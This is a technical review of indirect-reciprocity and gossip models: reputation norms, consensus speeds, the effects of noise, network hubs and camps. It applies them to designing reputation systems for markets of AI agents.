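An operator that publishes a log should therefore choose the norm carefully, or publish ratings as well. The failure of Stern Judging also depends on agents making independent errors of judgement. Agents that compute ratings from the same log with identical software and starting values would always agree.

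### Other ways to raise agreement

Kawakatsu and colleagues list several alternatives to gossip from earlier theory. The most direct is a public institution that monitors conduct and broadcasts ratings. If every agent adopts the ratings, h_G is 1 by definition. If agents adopt them only some of the time, the institution works like the single source, and at b/c = 5 a Q of 0.33 is enough.

Several competing institutions are less effective than one. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022) divides a population into equal groups that each share one set of ratings, with b/c at 2 and error rates of 2 per cent. Adding groups rapidly lowers the average reputation, which can make Stern Judging and Shunning unstable. Simple Standing resists agents that never help, regardless of the number of groups. Stern Judging tolerates more groups if agents interact mostly within their own group. In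 a market with rival rating registries, agents that use different registries may therefore disagree too often to keep cooperation stable, even if each registry is consistent within itself.

Agents can also learn from one another's actions without exchanging ratings. Kobe University (2026) describes a model by Yukari Jessica Tham and colleagues in which observers re-rate the recipient as well as the donor. Under the rule that worked particularly well, observers rate a recipient good if it receives help and bad if it doesn't. So when Charlie sees Alice refuse to help Bob, he adopts the bad opinion of Bob that her refusal reveals. The team tested more than a million combinations of norms and found 61 that were stable and highly cooperative, all of which re-rated recipients in some way.

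This doesn't contradict the proof about independent opinions, because a rule that copies the donor's apparent opinion makes opinions correlated. The drawback is that an agent can lose its good name because somebody else mistreated it, and Tham warns that the same tendency could contribute to exclusion or bullying. In a market, one hostile agent could damage a competitor's reputation just by refusing to deal with it.

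### Ways to tolerate disagreement

Other approaches reduce the harm that disagreement does without removing it. Under empathetic assessment, observers judge Alice by her own rating of Bob. Their opinions of Bob would still be independent, so h_G calculated from the image matrix would still equal r, but Alice's rating of Bob would now help to predict how they judge her. The impossibility proof doesn't apply, since it assumes that observers judge by their own ratings. At b/c = 5, observers need to judge empathetically only about 11 per cent of the time for cooperation to be stable. A designer who relied on h_G alone would wrongly conclude that such a market was unstable.

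Under lenient norms, disagreement can turn fewer acts into offences. Simple Standing never condemns help, and Generous Scoring forgives most refusals. Leniency protects well-meaning donors, but it also reduces the penalty for refusing or the reason to discriminate. Under public assessment, Glynatsi and colleagues compare Stern Judging and Simple Standing against all 15 other rules for deciding whom to help. The two norms have the same minimum b/c, but invaders do worse relative to residents under Stern Judging. Among the leading eight, Staying is stable over the widest range. It leaves the donor's rating unchanged whenever the recipient is bad.

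Graded scores also soften isolated errors, because one unfavourable observation need not turn a good reputation into a bad one, but they are not enough on their own to stabilise cooperation. Murase and Hilbe extend their proof to any number of reputation levels and again find that, when opinions are independent, either always helping or never helping does at least as well as discriminating. In the work where graded scores do stabilise cooperation, several agents watch the same act, so their opinions are already correlated.

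### Missing observations and missing ratings

In a large market, agents will miss most of what others do. Kim and Murase (2025), in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, show that the consequences depend on what happens to an agent's rating between observations.

Suppose that ratings are public and don't change until somebody observes a new act. If observers see only one act in ten, a refusal is ten times less likely to damage a donor's reputation, but the damage lasts ten times as long. The two effects cancel, so the conditions for stability don't change. This result requires agents to stay in the market long enough for the damage to affect them, and an operator that can replace its agents at will may avoid that. The result also fails under private assessment, where rarer observation reduces agreement because two agents are less likely to have seen the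 same act.

The case is different if a recipient's rating is sometimes unavailable. Kim and Murase assume that it is available with probability q, and that donor and observers always agree on whether it is. Full cooperation then requires agents to help recipients of unknown standing, and it is stable only if

qb > c

Ratings must be available at least a fifth of the time at b/c = 5, and at least two-thirds of the time at b/c = 1.5, because an agent with a good rating gets help for it only when the donor can tell that rating from a bad one.

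Fines can make up for some of the missing information. Suppose that, with b = 1.5 and c = 1, donors can give up 0.5 to impose a loss of 1 on a recipient they know to be bad. Ratings then need to be available only 40 per cent of the time. But Kim and Murase find that fines are counterproductive when the problem is mistaken assessments or failed deliveries. These errors put many cooperative agents in bad standing, and punishing them can leave everybody worse off than if nobody helped.

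Neither result covers agents that privately disagree about whether a reputation is known, which is probably the usual situation among AI agents with separate memories. Kim and Murase leave this case for future work.

### Invaders and mixtures outside the theory

The impossibility proof covers more invaders than the stability threshold does. When opinions are independent, residents see only how often an invader helps, so the way it judges others makes no difference. Once opinions are correlated, the way it judges others does matter, and an invader with a different norm may do better than the residents.

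Such an invader could profit because, in Murase and Hilbe's equations, Alice earns more the better she can predict Charlie's opinion of Bob. An agent might therefore stop observing for itself and follow the majority. If many agents did so, ratings would rest on fewer observations and could stop reflecting how agents behave, even as h_G rose. The theory also leaves out the effort of reaching agreement, which gives agents a reason to let others do the observing.

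The impossibility result covers only populations with at most two strategies, so failing to reach the threshold does not prove that cooperation must collapse. The result leaves open whether larger mixtures, such as those with both Simple Standing discriminators and unconditional helpers, can persist without agreement. Murase and Hilbe add that group structure could also support cooperation when opinions are uncorrelated.

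All these results concern exchanges between two agents. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies joint projects with public ratings, in which each member decides whether to contribute after seeing the reputations of all the others. It identifies 128 norms that sustain high cooperation among three agents, each with its own matching strategy. Under 12 of these norms, reputations can settle in two different states, one mostly good and one almost entirely bad. In exchanges between two agents, a population that starts with mostly bad reputations can recover as occasional errors restore some good ones. Under these 12 norms, a population may remain in the bad state even though all agents agree on each other's reputations.

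## Calculation: what the minimum costs in a large population

At b/c = 5 with errors of 2 per cent, the critical gossip duration, τ*, is 0.118. In a population of N agents, each agent must therefore copy about 0.118N opinions about each other agent between rounds of observation. If agents consult a single source instead, each needs one consultation for every three agents it rates, regardless of population size.

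The table gives the totals for one cycle, calculated from the formulas of Kawakatsu and colleagues. Their simulations covered only 100 agents.

| Population | Opinions each agent copies about one other agent | Opinions each agent copies in total | Opinions the whole population copies | Single source: consultations per agent in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 1,200 | 118,000 | 33 |
| 10,000 | 1,200 | 12 million | 118 billion | 3,300 |
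| 1,000,000 | 118,000 | 118 billion | 118 quadrillion | 330,000 |

Agents could send whole lists of ratings, which would reduce the number of messages but not the amount of data. A list of a million good-or-bad ratings takes up 125 kilobytes, so each agent in a population of a million would receive about 15 gigabytes per cycle. From a single source, it would need a third of one list, or about 42 kilobytes. (Copying whole lists would also link an agent's opinions of different parties, which the model treats as independent.)

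Whether this much gossip is worthwhile depends on the value of the transactions. In the model, an agent copies about 0.118N opinions for each pair of turns, one as donor and one as recipient. At the threshold, a discriminator earns 2.18 from each pair if c is 1. Gossip would use up these earnings if copying one opinion cost more than about 0.2 per cent of c with 10,000 agents, or 0.002 per cent with a million. Kawakatsu and colleagues treat gossip as free and leave costly gossip to future research.

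With a fixed number of rounds, peer gossip becomes less effective as the population grows, and it would have no effect in an infinite population. Twelve rounds remove 11 per cent of disagreements among 100 agents, 0.12 per cent among 10,000 and 0.0012 per cent among a million. With 12 rounds in a population of 10,000, discriminators could resist agents that never help only if b/c were above about 460. A single source avoids this problem because two agents that consult it get the same answer whatever the population size.

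### Why copying is slow

Random copying is as likely to raise the share of good ratings as to lower it. If 60 of 100 agents rate Charlie good and agents copy one at a time, the number of good ratings has typically risen or fallen by about 7 after an average of one copy per agent. In a population of 10,000 with the same starting share, it has typically changed by about 70 after the same average number of copies, which is 0.7 percentage points instead of 7. The agents reach agreement only when these random changes bring the share to 0 or 100 per cent.

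Physicists call this process the voter model. Redner (2017), in *Dynamics of Voter Models on Simple and Complex Networks*, calculates that N agents on a complete network, where every agent can copy every other, go from an even split to unanimity after an average of N ln 2 updates each. That is about 69 updates with 100 agents and 690,000 with a million. Stable cooperation doesn't require unanimity, but the time to reach any given level of agreement also grows in proportion to N.

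*Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes opinions, traced backwards, as random walks that merge when they meet. Alice copied her opinion of Charlie from somebody, who copied it from somebody else, and so on. Bob's opinion came through a similar chain. If the two chains meet at one agent, Alice and Bob hold the same opinion. In a large population, the chains can run for a long time without meeting.

Agents need fewer copies to reach agreement when they update one at a time. If Alice copies Bob while he keeps his opinion, the two agree, but if everybody copies at once, Bob's opinion may change at the same moment. Kawakatsu and colleagues therefore use half as many copies in their simulations, which update agents one at a time. *Comparison of voter and Glauber ordering dynamics on networks* gives the same rate, with disagreement decaying over a characteristic time of N/2 updates per agent. One-at-a-time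 copying would halve the table's figures for peer gossip but would not change how they scale with population.

### Averaging and majority voting

Copying is slow because a listener replaces its own opinion with that of just one other agent. Agents that combine opinions can agree much sooner. Under the DeGroot rule, a standard model of how people learn from one another, each agent replaces its score for Charlie with a weighted average of its own score and those of its peers. On a complete network with equal weights, all agents agree after one round, but each has to collect a score from every other agent.

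*Gossip Algorithms for Distributed Signal Processing* (Dimakis, Kar and colleagues, 2010) surveys a version for sensor networks that needs less communication, in which two random agents meet and both adopt the mean of their scores. On a complete network of n agents, bringing all scores within a relative error ε of the true average takes on the order of n log(1/ε) messages, so the number per agent doesn't depend on the size of the population.

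Majority voting is almost as fast. *Probabilistic consensus via polling and majority rules* (2013) analyses agents that poll two or more peers and change their opinion only if a large enough majority disagrees. The time to consensus grows with the logarithm of the population, compared with linear growth when agents copy a single peer. The chance of settling on the minority view falls exponentially as the population grows.

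The next table converts these rates into the number of reports each agent needs about one other agent. The averaging figures are based on how fast each meeting shrinks the squared differences between scores. For good-or-bad ratings, the average squared difference is the chance that two agents disagree. The voting figures are a rough calculation for agents that poll two peers at a time and switch only if both disagree with them. The calculation starts with 60 per cent of agents on one side and stops when one dissenter is left.

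| Rule | 100 agents | 10,000 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, to remove 11% of disagreement (τ*) | 12 | 1,200 | 118,000 |
| Copying, to remove 99% | 460 | 46,000 | 4.6 million |
| Pairwise averaging, to remove 99% | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Polling two peers, to near-unanimity | 13 | 22 | 31 |

In a population of a million, 31 reports gathered by polling produce more agreement than 118,000 copied opinions. τ* is the minimum for random copying, and a market that combines reports in another way has a different minimum. The formula for τ* can't be used to calculate that minimum, because voting changes average reputations as well as agreement.

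Given the model's error rates, this change would probably help cooperation. Suppose a population of discriminators starts with random ratings, so that the first vote on each agent is arbitrary. After that vote, everybody agrees on the recipients' ratings. About 97 per cent of the next observations of any discriminator then lead to a good rating, so the second vote puts nearly all discriminators in good standing.

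Both rules have drawbacks. Averaging produces a score, so agents need a cut-off to decide whether to help. If Charlie's average is close to the cut-off, small remaining differences between agents can still lead to opposite decisions. Coarse scores may also slow averaging down. *Convergence Time Analysis of Quantized Gossip Consensus on Digraphs* (2011) considers agents that can hold only whole-number values. On a complete network, its upper bound on the mean convergence time grows with n² if the agents only need to agree and with n³ if they need to agree on the average. Actual times could be much shorter than these bounds, but a market that averages ratings should let agents exchange fractions and not just whole stars. Voting is slowest when opinion is evenly split, and either result is then about equally likely.

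### Agreement without accuracy

Fast agreement is of little use if agents agree on the wrong rating. Error-free copying leaves the average reputation unchanged within a period of gossip, so it doesn't favour correct ratings over false ones.

Suppose that Charlie has behaved well, and that 90 of 100 agents rate him good. Redner shows that when agents copy one another until they all agree, the chance that they settle on an opinion equals the share that held it at the start. There is therefore a 10 per cent chance that all of them will rate Charlie bad. With averaging, every score approaches 0.9, and with majority voting nearly everybody will almost certainly rate him good.

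The same calculation explains why unlimited copying leads to the same average reputations as public assessment, 0.96 for discriminators and about 0.06 for refusers. The whole population ends up with the verdict of one random observer, so everybody regards about 4 per cent of discriminators as bad and about 6 per cent of refusers as good. Pooling the observations would correct most of these mistakes.

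False unanimity is unlikely near τ* because agents gossip so little. It becomes a realistic risk at a τ of about 1, the amount discriminators need to intend to help in 90 per cent of encounters. If 100 agents start from a 90-10 split and copy one at a time, they become unanimous after about 33 updates each, or a τ of about 0.65. A false rating lasts only until the next round of direct observation in the model, but it could last much longer in a market where agents rarely observe one another directly.

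Methods that combine opinions can also be fast but inaccurate. *Greedy Gossip with Eavesdropping* (2009) notes that broadcast gossip, in which one agent sends its value to all its neighbours at once, converges quickly but can settle far from the true average. A designer should therefore compare the agreed ratings with known conduct, for example by planting a few agents whose behaviour the operator controls.

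### Errors in transmission

So far, every listener has received exactly the opinion that the speaker holds. Kawakatsu and colleagues also study noisy gossip. A listener that copies a good rating ends up with a bad one with probability u, and a listener that copies a bad rating ends up with a good one with probability v. The model expresses these as scaled rates:

μ = Nu and ν = Nv

If noise is unbiased, meaning that μ and ν are equal, a μ + ν of 0.5 means that each transfer flips a rating with a probability of 0.25 per cent among 100 agents, 0.0025 per cent among 10,000, and 0.000025 per cent among a million. Larger populations tolerate less noise per transfer because ratings are passed on more often. By the end of the critical gossip duration, a rating has passed through about 12 transfers among 100 agents and 118,000 among a million.

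Noise shifts average reputations as well as reducing agreement. If a share r of the population rates an agent good before the gossip, the expected share afterwards is

s + (r − s)e^(−(μ+ν)τ), where s = ν/(μ + ν)

With unbiased noise, s is 1/2, so gossip pulls every reputation towards 1/2. At μ + ν = 0.5 and τ = 1, a reputation that starts at 0.96 drops to 0.78, and one that starts at 0.06 rises to 0.23. Because the gap between them narrows, refusing to help carries a smaller penalty.

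Under Stern Judging, more unbiased noise raises τ*. Solving the model's equations at b/c = 5 shows that τ* rises from 0.118 to about 0.13 when μ + ν is 0.5. Kawakatsu and colleagues also find that noise raises the minimum benefit-to-cost ratio even when gossip is unlimited, so agents cannot always make up for noise by gossiping longer.

According to the equations, the highest tolerable noise at b/c = 5 is a μ + ν of roughly 2, or about one flipped rating in every N transfers. An error rate of 1 per cent per transfer is therefore barely tolerable with 100 agents. With 10,000 agents, the same error rate makes μ + ν equal to 200, and two agents agree about a third agent hardly more often than by chance, however long they gossip.

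Shunning is an exception. Almost everybody is in bad standing under this norm, and noise introduces some good ratings, which makes it easier for discriminators to resist agents that never help.

### When errors favour one side

Gossip can also be biased, with ratings flipping more often in one direction than the other. Positive bias, which turns bad ratings into good ones, lowers τ* under all three norms. It raises average reputations, so donors and observers more often share a good opinion of the recipient, and observers then approve of help. At b/c = 5 and μ + ν = 0.5, τ* under Stern Judging falls to about 0.1 if all flips are from bad to good, which is lower than without noise.

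Positive bias also raises the reputations of agents that never help. With the same noise and a τ of 1, such an agent's reputation would rise from 0.06 to 0.43 during a single period of gossip. An operator should therefore be wary of deliberately adding positive bias, even though it seems beneficial according to the formula.

Negative bias always makes cooperation harder to sustain under Simple Standing and Shunning. Kawakatsu and colleagues report that under Stern Judging, negative bias raises τ* when noise is low. When μ + ν is 2 or 3.5, a slight negative bias still raises τ*, but a strong one lowers it, in some cases below its value without noise. Their explanation is that a population agrees sooner if nearly all flips go the same way, even if the shared opinion is bad.

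The reported result for strong negative bias is hard to reconcile with the published equations. If gossip turns almost every rating bad, discriminators help hardly anybody. When a discriminator does help someone it still rates good, the observer has probably heard that the recipient is bad and condemns the help. At b/c = 5 and a μ + ν of 2 or 3.5, with only negative flips, the equations give no gossip duration at which discriminators earn more than agents that never help. The reported pattern appears if refusers' reputations depend on ratings from before the gossip instead of after it, which may explain the difference. In both versions, there is little cooperation when the population agrees that nearly everybody is bad.

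In the model, all agents share the same bias and apply it to everyone. It doesn't cover agents that lie selectively to help allies or harm competitors.

### Free text, signed records and registries

These results suggest that AI agents should not rely on passing opinions along in free text. A language model may misread or misstate a rating each time it relays one, and a large market can tolerate only an extremely low error rate. A listener also can't tell whether ten similar reports come from ten observers or from one observer whose opinion has spread. If agents use free text, they should ask several agents that dealt directly with the rated party.

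Exact signed records solve both problems. If each observer signs its verdict, a listener can detect any later change, which brings u and v close to zero. The signature also identifies the observer, so a listener can count each verdict only once. A signature doesn't make the verdict correct or honest. The record should contain the verdict as well as the act, because under Stern Judging agents that see the same acts but judge them privately may still disagree.

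A record can also reach every agent quickly, because agents that receive it keep it and pass it on, whereas a copied opinion can replace a better one. *On the Influence of Graph Density on Randomized Gossiping* (2014) cites a proof by Pittel that, on a complete network, a message reaches all n agents in log₂ n + ln n steps plus a constant. Without the constant, that is about 11 steps for 100 agents and 34 for a million.

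Agents can agree without seeing every verdict, as long as they all use the same ones. Suppose a market circulates nine signed verdicts on each agent, and every agent adopts the majority view. If each verdict is correct 90 per cent of the time and mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong in fewer than one case in a thousand. Agents that hold all nine verdicts agree completely, and the number of verdicts per rated agent stays at nine however large the market becomes. To choose the nine observers, the market would need a rule that agents can't manipulate.

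A shared registry needs the fewest messages, but it concentrates them in one place. Dimakis and colleagues point out that sending data through a central node creates a bottleneck and a single point of failure, which is a main reason sensor networks use gossip. If each of a million agents looked up a third of the others, the registry would receive about 330 billion queries per cycle.

Most of these queries would be unnecessary in practice, because an agent needs a rating only when it is about to deal with somebody or judge how somebody was treated. With a registry, it can look up the rating then. Random copying doesn't allow this, since agents that have no dealings with Charlie still have to exchange opinions about him so that others get consistent answers when they ask.

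## Network models: when agents do not exchange ratings at random

The formula for τ* assumes that every agent is equally likely to copy every other. Agents in a real market would more likely ask their usual partners or a few well-known agents, and some groups might hardly exchange ratings. Kawakatsu and colleagues leave open when a divided or changing gossip network would split a population into camps, what happens if sources contradict one another, and how much it matters if agents gossip more within their own group than outside it. Work on these questions continues, for example in *Gossip Agents* (2026), which treats reputation as opinion dynamics on evolving networks. Most of the answers below come from older models, each covering one part of the problem.

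### Copying along links

In the voter model on a network, an agent can copy only the agents it is linked to. As long as the links connect everybody, directly or through others, the agents still end up unanimous, but how long they take depends on how the links are arranged. Sood and Redner note in *Voter Model on Heterogeneous Graphs* that, for N agents, the time grows with N² if they form a line and copy only the agents next to them, compared with N if every agent is linked to every other.

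They also derive the time for networks in which some agents have many more links than others:

T = N × (μ₁²/μ₂) × [−ω ln ω − (1 − ω) ln(1 − ω)]

T is the average number of updates per agent until all agree, μ₁ is the mean number of links, and μ₂ is the mean of the squared number of links. ω is the initial share of good opinions, with each agent weighted by its number of links. If every agent has the same number of links, μ₁²/μ₂ is 1 and the result is the same as on a complete network. The ratio shrinks as the number of links varies more between agents, so N × μ₁²/μ₂ acts as an effective population size.

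Suppose a market has 10,000 agents, of which 100 are hubs with 300 links each and the other 9,900 have 10 links each. The mean number of links is 12.9 and the mean square is 999, so the ratio is 12.9²/999, or 0.167. These agents reach agreement as fast as about 1,670 agents without hubs would. Starting from an even split, they need about 1,150 updates each instead of 6,900. If the same effective size applies to the critical gossip duration, each agent has to copy roughly 200 opinions about every other agent at b/c = 5, compared with 1,200 on a complete network. This is a rough estimate, because the formula of Sood and Redner ignores which agents share a link.

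The advantage grows with the population if larger networks also have larger hubs. When the number of agents with k links is proportional to k^(−2.5), the time to consensus grows only as N^(2/3), so a population 100 times larger takes about 22 times as long. *Voter Models on Heterogeneous Networks* (2007) reports one simulated run in which 200,000 agents on such a network reached consensus after 1,742 updates per agent. Starting from an even split, a complete network of that size would take about 139,000 updates per agent.

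*Reality Inspired Voter Models* (2018) describes two stages in this process. First, the share of good opinions among hubs quickly becomes the same as among other agents. This took fewer than two updates per agent in the run just described. Random fluctuations then slowly bring the whole population to one opinion.

### Hubs and the weight of their errors

The chance that an opinion spreads to every agent equals the share of link ends held by the agents who start with it. In the example, the hubs make up 1 per cent of the agents but hold 23 per cent of the link ends. If all the hubs wrongly rate Charlie bad and everybody else rates him good, there is a 23 per cent chance that the whole population will end up rating him bad. On a complete network, the chance would be 1 per cent. The extreme case is a star, where every other agent is linked only to the centre. Sood and Redner show that if the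 centre starts out disagreeing with all the others, its opinion spreads to everyone half the time.

If hubs misjudge as often as other agents, weighting changes neither the expected share of wrong opinions nor the chance of settling on a wrong one. But a fault that affects all the hubs, such as a flawed inspection method, does far more damage than the same fault in 100 ordinary agents. An operator could use the hubs' influence to its advantage by giving the most links to the agents that inspect work best.

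These results apply when agents ask for opinions. If agents instead push their opinions onto neighbours, many neighbours keep overwriting each hub's opinion. Redner finds that agreement is then slow, because it is hard to change the opinions of the many agents with few links. In the example, consensus would take about 28 per cent longer than without hubs, and a hub's opinion would carry only a thirtieth of the weight of an ordinary agent's. A designer who wants hubs to speed up agreement should therefore have agents request ratings.

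Links may also run in only one direction, as when thousands of agents consult a registry that does not consult them. *Voter model on heterogeneous directed networks* (2025) notes that consensus times are still poorly understood when links are one-way and some nodes have far more of them than others.

### How many camps can cooperation survive?

Connected agents become unanimous only if they gossip for long enough before the next round of observation. Two groups that rarely copy each other can therefore agree internally but never with each other, because their members form new, independent opinions in each round.

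In the simplest case, the population is split into K equal camps, whose members agree completely with each other and never gossip with other camps. Two random agents belong to the same camp with probability 1/K. For illustration, 1/K can stand in for Q², the probability that two agents both consult a single source. At b/c = 5 with errors of 2 per cent, Q² must be at least 0.112, which would allow up to eight camps.

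This substitution treats all agents as if they had the same reputation with everybody. *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* tracks separately how each camp rates its own members and outsiders. With two equal camps that follow Stern Judging, an agent has a 97 per cent chance of a good rating in its own camp but only a 47 per cent chance in the other. The chance is lower there because the two camps often disagree about whom the agent should have helped. Members of different camps disagree about a given agent more than half the time, while the substitution implies that they disagree 28 per cent of the time. It therefore overstates the average reputation, giving 0.83 instead of 0.72.

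The next table compares the largest number of camps in which discriminators can resist agents that never help. The last column comes from solving the camp model's equations.

| b/c | Using 1/K in place of Q² | Tracking each camp's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 18 | 17 |

The substitution gives the right number at b/c = 5, but it overestimates the stability of cooperation when b/c is only slightly above 1. Even with eight camps at b/c = 5, cooperation is stable only in a weak sense. Agents have a 97 per cent chance of a good rating in their own camp and about 50 per cent in each of the others, and donors intend to help in 56 per cent of encounters.

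Simple Standing handles a divided population better. With two camps, members have a 96 per cent chance of a good rating from their own camp and a 90 per cent chance of one from the other.

### A deviant that can tell camps apart

The limit of eight camps applies only to invaders that never help. Murase and Hilbe cover a wider range of invaders, but not those whose decisions depend on the recipient's camp.

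*Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity* (Nakamura and Masuda, 2012) gives the ratings needed to test such an invader. In the model, each group has one observer whose ratings all members share, and the observers make rare, independent mistakes. Under Stern Judging, almost all agents are in good standing with their own group, and half are in good standing with any given other group.

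Suppose that there are eight camps, b = 5 and c = 1, and agents meet at random. Ignoring errors, an agent's gain from helping depends on the recipient:

- If the recipient belongs to the agent's own camp, helping earns approval there. Each of the other camps is as likely to condemn the help as to approve of it. The agent gains standing with one-eighth of its future partners, which is worth 5/8, or 0.63. That is less than the cost.
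- If the recipient is an outsider whom the agent's camp rates good, helping earns approval in both the agent's camp and the recipient's. The gain is 2 × 5/8, or 1.25, which is more than the cost.

An agent therefore does best by refusing to help members of its own camp and helping outsiders in good standing. An agent that never helps also gains by refusing its own camp, but it loses more by refusing outsiders it would benefit from helping, so a test against agents that never help does not reveal the problem.

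In general, an agent gains by refusing to help its own camp once the number of camps exceeds b/c. With errors of 2 per cent and b/c = 5, cooperation is safe from this deviation with at most four camps, half the number in the table. The deviant needs to know which camp each agent belongs to, which could be easy to find out if camps correspond to operators or rating services.

### Dealing mostly with one's own camp

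Camps do less harm if their members mainly deal with one another. Nakamura and Masuda let a share θ of encounters take place within groups. With M groups, Stern Judging and very few errors, discriminators resist agents that never help if

b/c > (M − 1)(1 + θ)/[1 + (M − 3)θ + Mθ²]

With eight camps, the minimum b/c is 4.5 if agents meet at random (θ = 1/8) and 1.9 if half of their encounters are within their own camp (θ = 1/2). The minimum stays below 1/θ however many camps there are. A b/c above 1/θ also deters the camp-aware deviant, because helping a member of one's own camp is worthwhile when θb > c. At b/c = 5, agents should therefore have somewhat more than a fifth of their encounters within their own camp.

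The drawback is a divided market, in which agents discriminate against outsiders even though they all apply the same norm to everyone. They do so only because groups don't share their ratings.

Simple Standing causes much weaker favouritism, but Nakamura and Masuda find that b/c must be below 1/(1 − θ) for it to resist agents that always help. At b/c = 5, more than four-fifths of encounters must be within the group.

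These results assume that the camps are fixed. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment*, agents can move to the camp that earns more. If two camps follow the same norm, the larger one grows until it includes everybody. Its members hold the same opinions as more of the population, so they less often help agents that wouldn't help them in return. Competition between rating services could therefore end with a single service, even if no operator imposes one. When camps follow different norms, Stern Judging can usually win even when it starts in the minority.

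In the same work, however, agents that deal more with their own camp can always invade a population that deals more widely, unless outside partners offer a greater benefit. A market could therefore become a set of closed blocs before its rating services merge. Specialisation might prevent this, because agents would then need services that their own camp doesn't provide.

### Competing sources without camps

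Several sources create camps only if each agent sticks to one of them. If each agent instead picks one of K sources at random for every rating it looks up, any two agents get their rating of Charlie from the same source with probability 1/K. There are then no insiders or outsiders, and the camp-aware deviant has no camps to exploit. The substitution, which was only an approximation for camps, is exact in this case if the sources judge independently. With two sources, the average reputation under Stern Judging rises from 0.72 to 0.83 just because agents switch between them.

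Agents could also ask two sources about the same party, though a laboratory experiment suggests that this has a drawback. In *Evaluating mechanisms that could support credible reputations and cooperation*, Samu and Takács (2021) had 234 students play the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players decide whether to cooperate, and send each other positive, neutral or negative messages about third parties. In some sessions, players could ask for a second message about the same person, while in the control sessions the second message was about someone new.

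Cooperation averaged 30.9 per cent with cross-checking and 41.8 per cent in the control sessions. Players also trusted one another less when they could cross-check, with an average score of 37.5 out of 100 compared with 47.9. One possible reason is that a second report about one person takes the place of a first report about another. Players also used only 74 per cent of their opportunities to send messages, compared with 95 per cent in the control, partly because a second message required a request. With four sessions in each condition, differences between the groups of students could account for some of the gap. The experiment suggests that a market should add messages for second opinions, so that agents don't end up knowing about fewer partners.

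### Rating whole groups

Agents that know little about outsiders may rate them by their group. A purchasing agent might give all agents from one operator the same rating. In *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012), observers rate both the donor and the donor's group after each act, and can judge dealings within and between groups by different norms. According to Nakamura and Masuda, favouritism is stable in that model only if agents apply a double standard, such as approving of help for insiders and disapproving of the same help for outsiders. In their own model, favouritism needs no double standard, because agents have individual ratings of outsiders but share them only within the group.

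Group ratings greatly reduce the number of ratings that agents have to exchange. But they weaken the incentive to work carefully, since the whole group shares the credit or blame for each agent's conduct.

Networks can also produce bias. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) describes a model by Stewart and Raihani in which agents form stereotypes and become pessimistic about whether outsiders will cooperate. If pessimistic agents stop dealing with outsiders, they may never get the experience that would correct their opinion.

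Some ways of gossiping create hostile groups where none existed. *Dynamical Models Explaining Social Balance and Evolution of Cooperation* (Traag, Van Dooren and De Leenheer, 2012) compares two rules for how Bob updates his opinion of John. Under the first, Bob asks everybody else about John and gives more weight to the people he likes. Under the second, Bob talks to John about everybody else, and likes John more if the two agree and less if they disagree. The second rule almost always splits the population into two factions that are friendly internally and hostile to each other.

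In their simulations, agents that follow the second rule can still out-compete agents that never help, while those that follow the first can't do so for any b/c below 20. The minimum b/c for the second rule is about 1.72√n for n agents, or 17 for 100 agents. Under Stern Judging, random copying would need very little gossip at such a ratio. Judging others by whether they share one's opinions therefore seems to need a higher b/c to sustain cooperation than random copying does, although the two models differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

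Bae, Shimada and Baek (2025), in *Indirect reciprocity as a dynamics for weak balance*, show that indirect reciprocity can also lead to weak balance, in which a population can split into more than two mutually hostile groups and an enemy's enemy need not be a friend. Disagreement under a strict norm can therefore organise a population into camps, as well as lower reputations at random.

### When agents can choose and exclude partners

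In all the stability models discussed so far, agents can't avoid meeting those they distrust. *Evolution of gossip-based indirect reciprocity on a bipartite network* (Giardini and Vilone, 2016) simulates agents that can keep distrusted partners out of their groups. A bipartite network has two kinds of nodes, here agents and groups. Each link connects an agent to a group, so an agent can belong to several groups at once.

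Each group starts with some fixed members and fills its remaining places with agents about whom its members' average opinion is non-negative. If too few agents qualify, it fills the places at random. The members then play a public goods game. Cooperators contribute 1 to a common pot, defectors contribute nothing, and each member receives 0.85 for every unit in the pot. An agent's strategy is fixed, so it can't cooperate selectively, and a bad reputation matters only because it keeps an agent out of groups.

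After each game, members add 1 to their score for everyone who contributed and subtract 1 from their score for everyone who didn't. The agents then gossip, each speaking about 50 times and listening about 50 times. The listener replaces its score for a third party with the average of its own and the speaker's. After one to five gossip stages, the more successful agents tend to pass on their strategies, and all scores return to zero.

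Giardini and Vilone conclude that cooperation requires a lot of gossip. In groups of 4, cooperators outcompete defectors only when there are at least five gossip stages, but in groups of 20, two stages are enough. A single stage has no effect because it comes after the only game.

These thresholds reflect the effects of play as well as gossip, because each additional stage also adds another game. A game in a group of 20 gives each member direct experience of 19 others, compared with 3 in a group of 4. Each contribution lowers the contributor's own payoff by 0.15 and raises the other members' combined payoff by 2.55 in a group of 4, or 16.15 in a group of 20. Both differences help to explain why larger groups need fewer stages.

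Even five stages provide little gossip by the measure used for τ*. With 200 agents, each stage gives an agent about one report for every four other agents, and only the first four stages can influence a later game, so an agent gets about one useful report per rated agent. At a comparable benefit-to-cost ratio of 17, the formula for τ* requires about three copies per rated agent between rounds of observation, even when agents copy one at a time.

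In Giardini and Vilone's model, gossip and partner choice sustain cooperation only in combination. When groups of 4 have only fixed members, cooperation disappears even with five gossip stages. When groups can choose members but gossip has no effect, cooperation also disappears, though more slowly. When only agents with no bad opinion of each other can gossip, cooperation declines faster as groups have fewer places to fill, so even reports from defectors are useful.

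Partner choice also changes which errors matter most. Under Stern Judging without partner choice, gossip that turns bad ratings into good ones lowers τ*. In this model, where agents can choose partners, such errors do more harm than turning good ratings into bad ones, because they let defectors into groups. With groups of 4, cooperation survives even if listeners mistake nearly half of all good reports for bad ones. Gossip that errs in both directions does the most harm. An operator should therefore find out whether agents can exclude one another before deciding which errors to tolerate.

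When agents can't choose their partners, observers judge any agent that refuses to help, so a discriminator needs them to share its opinion of the recipient. In Giardini and Vilone's model, no observer penalises a group for turning a candidate away, so the group only needs to know enough about the candidate, whether or not outsiders agree. Cooperation then depends on how far accurate reports of misconduct spread among potential partners, which τ* doesn't measure.

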